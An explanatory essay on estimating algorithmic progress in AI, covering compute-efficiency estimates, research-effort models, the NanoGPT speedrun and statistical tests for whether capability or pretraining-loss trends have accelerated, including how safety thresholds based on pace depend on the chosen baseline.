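| Family used to estimate $k$ | $k$ | Yearly rise in $b$ | Yearly saving (95% range) | Share due to methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times (2–10) | 53% |
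| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times (1–10) | 47% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times (7–50) | 70% |

A small $k$ raises the estimated saving in two ways. It attributes more of the capability gain to better methods, and it makes each unit of that gain equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

The share due to methods varies much less than the saving, because the exponential magnifies small differences. On this evidence, it is safer to say that roughly half of the recent gain came from methods than that methods improve sixfold a year. Both statements depend on a formula in which better methods have the same value at every scale.

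### When an invention is worth more at larger scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablation experiments, removing one improvement from a model and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the change of basic design, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects. Even after adding improvements from the literature that they didn't test, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

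They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. The most important comparison was between the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and the LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute. Extending the two curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. The smaller improvements after the first Transformers gave about the same gain at every scale tested.

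Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to the budgets of 2023 and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain. The move to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the explained gain on a logarithmic scale.

An invented example shows what this does to a yearly rate. Suppose that an old method needs $G$ times as much compute as a new one, and that this saving grows with the old method's compute $F$:

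$$G=10\left(\frac{F}{10^{19}}\right)^{1/4}.$$

The saving is 10-fold at $10^{19}$ FLOP and 100-fold at $10^{23}$. If training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the saving rises by a factor of $4.1^{1/4}=1.42$, or 42%, every year. A historian who compares each year's best model with the old method will therefore report steady algorithmic progress, even if nobody has invented anything since the new method appeared, while a comparison with the new method would show no progress.

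Two correct comparisons of the same methods can also give different results, depending on whether the old or the new model is the one to be matched. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* raises this problem for any two dates. In the example, the new method can match an old model trained with $10^{19}$ FLOP with a tenth of the compute, but the old method would need about 216 times as much compute to match a new model trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP.

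A yearly rate therefore has to come with a scale and a reference method. Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones. Their evidence for the largest gains is indirect, because none of their models had more than 29 million weights and the 2023 figures extrapolate the curves across many orders of magnitude. They also don't know how many developers used the older rule for dividing compute.

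The 2024 text study had already tested formulas in which the effect of scale changed over time. These formulas predicted held-back results almost as well as the main formula did, so the historical data couldn't rule out scale dependence.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the size of the distortion depends on how people measure progress. He guesses that AI companies compare their methods every few months, which would make the distortion small. Both sets of methods in such a comparison already include the older inventions, so most of the growth in those inventions' value cancels out. Companies could check this by publishing their measurements.

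### Better data and borrowed compute

"Algorithmic progress" usually includes better training data, although collecting and filtering text differs from designing a network. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effects of data and model design separately with an experiment like the one on SAT solvers. They chose a published model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained different combinations. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency and better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

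Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text isn't a fair comparison between models trained on different kinds of text. But this choice may overstate the gain from data. Some of the newer collections were filtered to select text likely to improve a model's performance, so higher scores on tests of this kind may partly reflect practice for them. Gundlach and colleagues, who used loss, put the gain from data at no more than threefold and considered even that highly uncertain.

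The result may also not hold for large models. Small models have little capacity to spare, so they benefit from carefully selected text, but a large model can probably learn from a mixture of good and bad text. Patel and Han think the main value of better designs was to make larger training runs possible. Without these designs, large runs may become unstable or run out of memory. A comparison at $10^{19}$ FLOP can't measure that benefit, because even the 2019 design works at that scale.

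Estimates can also miss compute that went into producing the training data. In *distillation*, developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose that a model once needed $10^{24}$ FLOP to reach a certain score, and that a distilled model now reaches it with $10^{23}$. Counting only the distilled model's own training suggests that methods improved tenfold, but if the stronger model took $10^{25}$ FLOP to train, the whole process used about ten times as much compute as before. Training on text that other models have written causes the same problem. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate for this reason, but outsiders don't always know which models are distilled.

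Distillation particularly affects estimates of *catch-up* progress, the fall in compute needed to reach a level that a model has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates this at 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The analysis fits a line through the models that reached each capability level with less training compute than any before them, and it includes gains made after pretraining. But the result depends heavily on a few models, such as LLaMA 3.1-405B and Grok 3, that were probably inefficient for their time, so later models could easily improve on them. It also counts only training compute, although reasoning models do more of their computing when they answer questions.

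The estimates are easier to compare as yearly rates.

| What the estimate holds fixed | Period | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Loss on standard texts | 2012–2023 | 2.8 times (1.8–5.3) |
| Score on ten easy benchmarks, at $10^{19}$ FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.9 times |
| Capability score at the frontier | Mostly 2023–2025 | 6 times (1–50) |
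| A capability level already reached | 2023–2025 | 16–60 times |

The recent rates are higher, but this isn't good evidence that methods have started to improve faster, because those estimates also include more kinds of improvement and come from larger models.

### Anthropic's account of its own models

Outsiders' estimates also depend on guesses about training compute. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's records, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure.

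In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new records, with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that this includes reinforcement learning. By comparison, Our World in Data gives an estimate of about $9.4\times10^{26}$ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

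This is important evidence because Anthropic knows the compute figures that everyone else has to estimate. Kaplan also said that public estimates had typically been too high. If so, outsiders have underestimated the contribution of methods. In the formula $C=k\ln F+b$, tripling the estimate of $F$ lowers $b$ by $0.168\times\ln 3=0.18$ units, which is more than half a year's progress in methods. Overestimating $F$ by the same factor for every model wouldn't change the trend, but if that factor grew over the years, algorithmic progress would look slower than it was.

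However, the disclosure doesn't show how much of the progress came from methods. The word "most" means that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, as noted in a reply to backslashN. Training compute also excludes the experiments that produced the methods.

Other figures from Kaplan show that much of the improvement came after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A study of pretraining alone, like the one from 2024, would have found almost no progress between them. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the ten-point gain isn't all due to better methods.

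### Training efficiency and price

The price of reaching a given score can fall much faster or more slowly than the compute needed to train for it. Users pay for running a model, and the cost of an answer is roughly

$$\text{operations per word}\times\text{words per answer}\times\text{cost per operation}.$$

Better chips lower the last term, and the seller adds a profit margin to the total. A company can therefore cut prices to win customers without improving its methods.

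Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. In an invented example, two models have equal ability. One has 100 billion weights and is trained on 2 trillion words or parts of words, which takes about $1.2\times10^{24}$ FLOP. The other has 25 billion weights and is trained on 16 trillion, which takes $2.4\times10^{24}$. The smaller model uses twice as much compute in training but only a quarter as much per word when it runs. If the smaller model were released second, a chart of prices would show a fourfold improvement even though training had not become more efficient.

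Patel and Han write that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times as much data as would make the best use of their training compute, because this keeps the models small and cheap to run. Reasoning models push prices up instead, because they raise scores by producing many more words per answer. A price trend is the right measure of when a business could afford AI, but it is a poor measure of algorithmic progress unless the analyst also knows the chips used, the length of the answers and the profit margins.

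### What research effort produces

Better methods come from research, so a fuller explanation has to ask how much effort each improvement took. Economists use an *idea production function* for this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, begin with a version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

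$L$ is research labour and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency. The exponent $\lambda$ is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in output when an input rises by 1%. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a 1% increase in researchers produces about 0.5% more progress. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder further progress becomes as methods improve.

Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate of efficiency, $g_A=L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. If ideas get harder to find, this rate stays constant only when $L^{\lambda}$ grows as fast as $A^{\beta}$. With research labour growing at rate $g_L$, that means $\lambda g_L=\beta g_A$, so

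$$r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}=\frac{g_A}{g_L}.$$

The ratio $r$ is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. It matters especially if AI takes over the research. If the amount of useful research then grows in proportion to $A$, substituting $A$ for $L$ gives $g_A=A^{\lambda-\beta}$, which rises over time if $r$ is above 1 and falls if $r$ is below 1.

The value of $r$ depends on what the analyst counts as effort. If efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles, $r$ is $\ln 3/\ln 2 \approx 1.6$. But if the analyst also counts the compute used for experiments, and the combined input grows fourfold a year, $r$ is about 0.8. An analyst could therefore conclude from the same history either that automated research would speed up without limit or that it would gradually slow down.

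Cunningham and colleagues consider several inputs to AI research, including experiments, data and the compute that runs AI agents. A shortage of any one can hold back the rest. Progress sustains its own acceleration if a 1% gain in efficiency raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1%, with outside inputs held constant. From existing data, they calculate that this would require each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though the effect seems to be growing. The 9% figure relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, which are hard to check.

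More reliable estimates would need data that only AI companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast efficiency is rising internally, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Even people with access to such records can find them hard to interpret. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the evidence the company had redacted was open to several plausible interpretations.

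A dispute about that assessment shows how much the choice of inputs matters. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports that METR attributed 80% of the speed-up in the company's research to AI. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

If AI triples useful labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes 1.8 times as fast. If research compute also triples, progress becomes three times as fast, and compute accounts for 45% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more compute once AI made its researchers more productive, and that allowing for this lowers AI's share to less than half.

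He infers the extra compute from the company's incentives, so the exact share is uncertain. How much credit AI deserves also depends on why Anthropic bought the compute. If it did so because AI had become so useful, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute. AI would deserve credit for both in that comparison, even though the formula assigns nearly half to compute.

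### A record with a fixed goal

The NanoGPT speedrun is one of the few cases where outsiders can see both the progress and some of the effort. It is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants may change the design and the code, but the hardware (eight Nvidia H100 chips), the text and the target loss of 3.28 stay the same. The best time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026, after 82 successive records.

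The total speed-up is about 33-fold in 23 months, or six-fold a year, but most of it came early, when contestants were copying or adapting known techniques. From January 2025, when most contributions became original, training time fell by 57% in about 15 months, which means speed roughly doubled each year. The contest measures time rather than operations, so it also rewards code that keeps the chips busier. It is also uncertain whether every improvement would help a model of frontier size.

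METR estimated how much human work these gains took. Two leading contestants said they had spent about 140 hours on six records that together cut the time by 9.8%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, then raised those estimates by 58% because the model had underestimated the contestants' own totals. The two methods gave 14 to 16 hours per 1% improvement. METR valued this work at $150 an hour and used a round figure of $2,500 per 1% improvement.

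The research effort needed for a 1% gain hardly changed while the record fell from about three minutes to one and a half. In the idea production function, this effort is proportional to $A^{\beta}$. If it stays the same when $A$ doubles, then $2^{\beta}=1$ and $\beta$ is zero, so ideas were not getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The estimate also leaves out research that contestants borrowed from published papers, and much of the time they spent thinking about the contest between records.

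In July 2026 METR used the $2,500 figure to compare people with AI agents. It defined an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which the agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to find easy gains quickly and then stall, so they achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of about $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, cutting training time by about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best agents' ideas, but described most of them as adjustments to settings.

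The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Experiments made up 70–90% of the agents' costs in most runs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted much of that money. The agents also worked alone, so the test doesn't measure how much they would have helped a human contestant. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, which came out two months later.

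## How can one tell whether progress has sped up?

If AI agents are doing a growing share of AI research, progress should get faster and the trend in capabilities should bend upwards. Almost any chart of AI progress seems to contain such a bend, but it is much harder to show that the bend is real, because there are few frontier models, their scores are noisy, and people usually test for a change only after they think they have seen one.

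### Why a bend is hard to establish

Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 on its capabilities index, with a confidence range of 151.5 to 158.4. GPT-5.2, released a few weeks later in December 2025, scored 152.0, with a range of 149.0 to 157.0. The width of each range equals about half a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

This noise makes slopes uncertain. If models come out at times $t_i$ and each score has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the fitted slope is

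$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t\,)^2}} .$$

If each score has an error of 2 points and five models are spread evenly over a year, the standard error of the slope is 2.5 points a year. Comparing five models from one year with five from the next gives a standard error of 3.6 for the difference between the two slopes. A doubling of the pace from 7 to 14 points a year would be only about two standard errors, barely distinguishable from no change. If the second group of models covers only six months, the standard error of the difference rises to 5.7. Waiting longer usually helps more than adding another model or two.

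Choosing the date of the break after seeing the data makes false alarms more likely. An analyst who tests one date at the usual 5% level will wrongly find a break one time in twenty. Testing ten dates would give a false alarm 40% of the time if the tests were independent. Tests of neighbouring dates use nearly the same data, so the true figure is lower but still well above 5%.

Data can make it fairly clear that progress sped up while leaving open whether it is still speeding up. Consider an invented series that scores 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 in successive years. Two straight lines that meet at the fourth score fit it perfectly, which would mean that progress sped up once and then held steady. A smooth quadratic curve, which would mean that progress is still speeding up, passes within 0.3 of every score. Five years after the last score, the second line reaches 17 and the quadratic reaches 22.

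### Fitting a broken line

The simplest test for a sudden change uses a line with one bend:

$$y=a+bt+c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau).$$

The slope is $b$ before the breakpoint $\tau$ and $b+c$ after it. A computer tries many values of $\tau$, finds the best $a$, $b$ and $c$ for each, and keeps the version with the smallest squared error. A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the analyst also needs a penalty for the extra flexibility. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion,

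$$\text{BIC}=n\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right)+k\ln n,$$

where $n$ is the number of models, RSS is the sum of squared errors and $k$ is the number of quantities estimated. The lower BIC wins. The straight line has two such quantities and the broken line has four, including the date of the break. With 12 models, the broken line wins only if it cuts the squared error by more than 34%.

Ho and colleagues applied a cruder rule to the capability scores from their "Rosetta Stone" model. They fitted a broken line to the frontier models' scores and counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope was at least twice the first. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break in spring 2024 and by 0.689 a year after it. The ratio was 1.95, so the best-known acceleration in recent AI fell just below their threshold. They note that Kwa and colleagues' time horizons gave a similar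 ratio, since growth is 1.75 times as fast when the doubling time falls from seven months to four.

The estimated break came several months before the first reasoning models, which are the usual explanation for it. They could still be the cause. If capability jumped when they arrived, a fitted line that can change slope but not jump would have to steepen earlier to reach the new level.

To test the method's reliability, Ho and colleagues simulated models whose capabilities began improving twice as fast in a known year. They generated benchmark scores from these models, added random noise, and tried to detect the acceleration from the scores alone. With moderate noise, and if every model sped up, they detected the change within two or three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Surprisingly, the size of the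 acceleration made little difference.

Ho and colleagues also simulated histories with no acceleration. The method wrongly detected one in 38% of them on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. At the average rate, a detection can multiply the odds of a real acceleration by at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Someone who gave an acceleration a 50% chance beforehand should then be at most about 72% confident. Ho and colleagues call the method "fairly *ad hoc*" and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that people then check against other evidence.

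### Testing curves on results they haven't seen

Prediction is a stricter test of a curve than fit, because a curve that bends to follow noise will usually predict badly. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared eight curves by how well they predicted.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a+bt$ | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Can jump and change slope |
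| Broken line | One line, or two if BIC favours a break | Can change suddenly |
| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$ | Rises, depending on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Becomes infinite at a fixed date |

The method is called expanding-window cross-validation:

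1. Choose a starting date that leaves at least four or five results before it. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), this was June 2024.
2. Fit every curve to the results up to that date.
3. Use each curve to predict the results of the next six months, and record the typical size of its errors.
4. Add the next result to the training data, refit the curves and predict again, until the data run out.
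5. Average each curve's errors. The curve with the smallest average wins.

Epoch AI measured errors over several periods but chose six months as the main one in advance, so it could not pick whichever period gave the most striking answer. It then repeated the comparison with single results or short stretches of data removed, and any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these repeats also counted among the best. This shows roughly which curves are nearly tied, but it is not a formal significance test.

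The frequency of releases can also distort the comparison. A company that releases six small updates instead of one large one adds more points to the chart without making faster progress. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, including drawing a line between successive records and reading off a value for every day. The main conclusions were the same each time.

### Three accelerations and an exception

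Epoch AI applied the curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. On the first three, a single straight line from 2023 onwards predicted clearly worse than curves that allowed progress to speed up. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started above the earlier trend and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several smooth accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

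The three results are less independent than they seem. The mathematics index draws on three benchmarks that were also part of Ho and colleagues' capability scale: MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME, a school mathematics competition. The measures also concentrate on mathematics and programming. Companies have tried to improve their models at both subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check, such as legal advice or history essays.

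On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on work under such tight limits. However, the record includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change of pace, and the result is better treated as inconclusive than as evidence of steady progress.

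Cross-validation doesn't remove every benefit of hindsight either. By 2026 analysts knew that reasoning models were important, so the split was an obvious curve to try, but an analyst in early 2024 would have had no reason to include it. A good prediction also doesn't identify a cause, because around the same time developers began to use more reinforcement learning, models began to write out long chains of reasoning, and the computing power used to answer each question rose.

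### One break at each company

A frontier trend follows whichever company is ahead, so a change at one company can look like a change in the whole field. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), separated the index by company and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their pace of improvement roughly doubled. Each company had sped up once, and the frontier's pace hadn't quadrupled.

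In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed and attributed most of the change to AI's help with research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that growth in training compute had not sped up at the same time, which makes compute a less likely explanation. But METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, and Anthropic redacted the details. Nostalgebraist asks why the speed-up shouldn't just be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than it did at OpenAI. Nobody attributed OpenAI's 2024 speed-up to help from coding agents, because the agents of the time weren't good enough.

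The shape of the break is also disputed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's internal capability index with different trend lines. After the break, METR's line rose by 29 points a year. According to dprkay, the scores also fit a jump when the first Mythos model appeared, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination. The choice between these fits affects forecasts a good deal because a steeper slope, unlike a one-time jump, keeps adding to the total.

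More data should eventually distinguish between the two explanations of Anthropic's break. If reinforcement learning caused a single change of pace, the new trend should stay roughly straight. If better AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the slope should keep rising, unless new ideas become harder to find about as fast as AI speeds up the search for them.

### Pretraining loss as a ruler

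Capability scores depend on a changing collection of tests. Pretraining loss comes from a single test that can stay the same for years. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next word, including the right one. If $p_i$ is the probability that it gives to the $i$-th correct word or part of a word (a *token*) in a long text, the loss is

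$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i .$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 to three correct tokens, its losses are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.61, and the average loss $L$ is 0.84. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. *Perplexity* is $e^L$, which is 2.3 here, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Prediction is mathematically equivalent to compression, because a good predictor can store text in fewer bits. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to 1.31 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 to 1.10.

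Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, measured on the same held-back sample of the company's code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

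For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a broken line to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a four- to tenfold increase, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the recent pace and almost three years at the old one.

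### Is the bend in OpenAI's losses real?

The ratio is large partly because the first slope is small. Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress over that period came mostly from later stages of training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

Some of the flat stretch could be an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the figures may not allow for this. If a passage has a total loss of 27, the loss per token is 0.90 when the passage is cut into 30 tokens, but 1.00 when a new tokeniser cuts it into 27 longer ones, even though the predictions are equally good. An uncorrected change would hide improvement at GPT-4o and make the earlier slope look too shallow. It would not explain why the loss fell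 so quickly in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again.

The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the shape of the curve might come from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI acknowledges that its held-back sample is small. Because the sample consists of code, a developer could also lower the loss by putting more code in the training data, which might not improve the model's predictions of other kinds of text. Raschka would like the losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would help show whether better methods or larger training runs caused the fall.

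A rough calculation with scaling laws makes the bend look even sharper. If we ignore the part of the loss that no model can eliminate, these laws imply that each doubling of effective compute cuts the loss by about the same percentage. The loss fell by about 2.4% a year before 2026 and has fallen by about 19% a year since, so effective compute for pretraining would have to double about eight times as often as before. If it had been doubling once a year, it would now be growing 256-fold a year, which is hard to believe as a lasting change. It seems more likely that OpenAI's pretraining had improved unusually slowly until 2026 and then caught up.

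In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have fixed its problems with scaling up pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research and used computing power it had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and gw writes that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 left enough time for another large training run. Gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

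If gw is right, the long-run average is a better guide to the future than either of METR's two slopes. Together, the slopes imply a fall of about 0.2 between 2022 and November 2026, or roughly 0.045 a year. The pace in 2026 was about three and a half times that, and on gw's explanation it should drop once the backlog is used up. A continued steep fall through 2027 would be strong evidence against this explanation.

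Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026, and it gives gw's account some indirect support. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's losses also fell faster in 2026, but that the change was less distinct than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's losses had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's stayed fairly flat. One would expect this if much of OpenAI's speed-up was catching up. But the two companies measured loss on different texts, so one can't directly compare either the levels or the slopes of their curves.

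### Why the capability scores didn't bend in 2026

If OpenAI's base models suddenly improved so much faster, one would expect its capability scores to rise faster too. METR found no such acceleration at that time in the ECI or in its own capability index. Techkoll reports that Megan Kinniment and two colleagues at METR offered a possible explanation in a research note of 5 December. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use a longer answer, for instance by reasoning for many pages before giving a final answer. Improving either skill raises benchmark scores, since the indexes let models write as much as they need, but only better text prediction lowers the loss.

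A hypothetical example shows how this could produce a straight line. In 2025 a company gains 14 points on a capability score, 2 from better pretraining and 12 from better use of long answers. In 2026 it gains 10 from pretraining and 4 from long answers. The loss curve bends sharply between the two years, but the capability score rises by 14 points in each. METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports. Published results for the same models with short and long answers would help to test it.

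GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest example of the gap between capability scores and pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their scores as 127 and 149, although their pretraining losses were roughly equal. At 14 points a year, the 22-point difference amounts to more than a year and a half of frontier progress. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

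Besides this blind spot, Kaplan objects that developers could easily game a limit based on loss, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica, citing Anthropic's post, adds that companies held back by a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train. These objections apply to using loss as a speed limit. Loss is still a good measure of past progress, but of only one part of it.

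### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

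The following month, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

The two statements can both be true, because AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster if each further gain has become harder to achieve or other inputs have grown more slowly. More frequent releases also don't necessarily mean faster improvement, which is why Epoch AI allows for release frequency. The October report is better evidence about the pace because it dealt with a measured trend, while the November remark was an executive's judgement about causes and gave no figure for what would have happened otherwise. A single model above the trend line can't show whether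 progress has sped up, because it could be a lucky result, a one-off jump or the first point on a steeper trend.

### Thresholds that depend on the baseline

Developers can build an acceleration test into a safety policy, for instance by promising extra safeguards once progress reaches twice its past pace. Whether progress meets that threshold depends on which past pace is used as the baseline, even though the rule looks objective. The table applies the rule to four baselines from the ECI and from Ho and colleagues' scale, converted to index points. It shows whether the recent frontier pace of 14 points a year would trigger the safeguards, and whether a hypothetical pace of 20 would.

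| Baseline | Past pace | Alarm at | At 14 a year | At 20 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models without reasoning | 6 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier before spring 2024 | 8.4 | 16.8 | No | Yes |
| Frontier in Ho and colleagues' full series | 13 | 26 | No | No |
| Frontier since the first reasoning models | 14 | 28 | No | No |

None of these baselines is obviously wrong, so a company that wanted to avoid the alarm could choose a later one, and a critic could choose an earlier one.

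Pretraining loss is even more sensitive to the choice of baseline. The 2026 pace of 0.156 a year is seven times the pace from 2022 to early 2026. But GPT-4's loss was about 0.08 lower than that of GPT-3.5, which Epoch AI dates to March 2022, a year before GPT-4. The 2026 pace is just under double the pace over that year, so the same rule would not indicate a speed-up. The one-year baseline is poor because it rests on two models, but the longer one isn't very good either, because it covers a period in which a company had trouble with pretraining.

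Pachocki's proposal needs no baseline because it sets limits at levels of loss and other measurements. Companies would agree not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. They would still have to choose the levels.

A rule based on pace also has to allow for false alarms. The lowest error rate in Ho and colleagues' simulations was 14%. A company that checked every three months using a method with that error rate would have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the checks were independent. Overlapping data would lower that figure somewhat. Requiring several measures to agree would also reduce false alarms, but it would delay the response to a real acceleration.

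Updating the baseline every year would be the worst choice. If the pace of progress rose by 40% each year, comparing each year with the one before would never show a doubling, even though the pace would be more than five times its starting level after five years.
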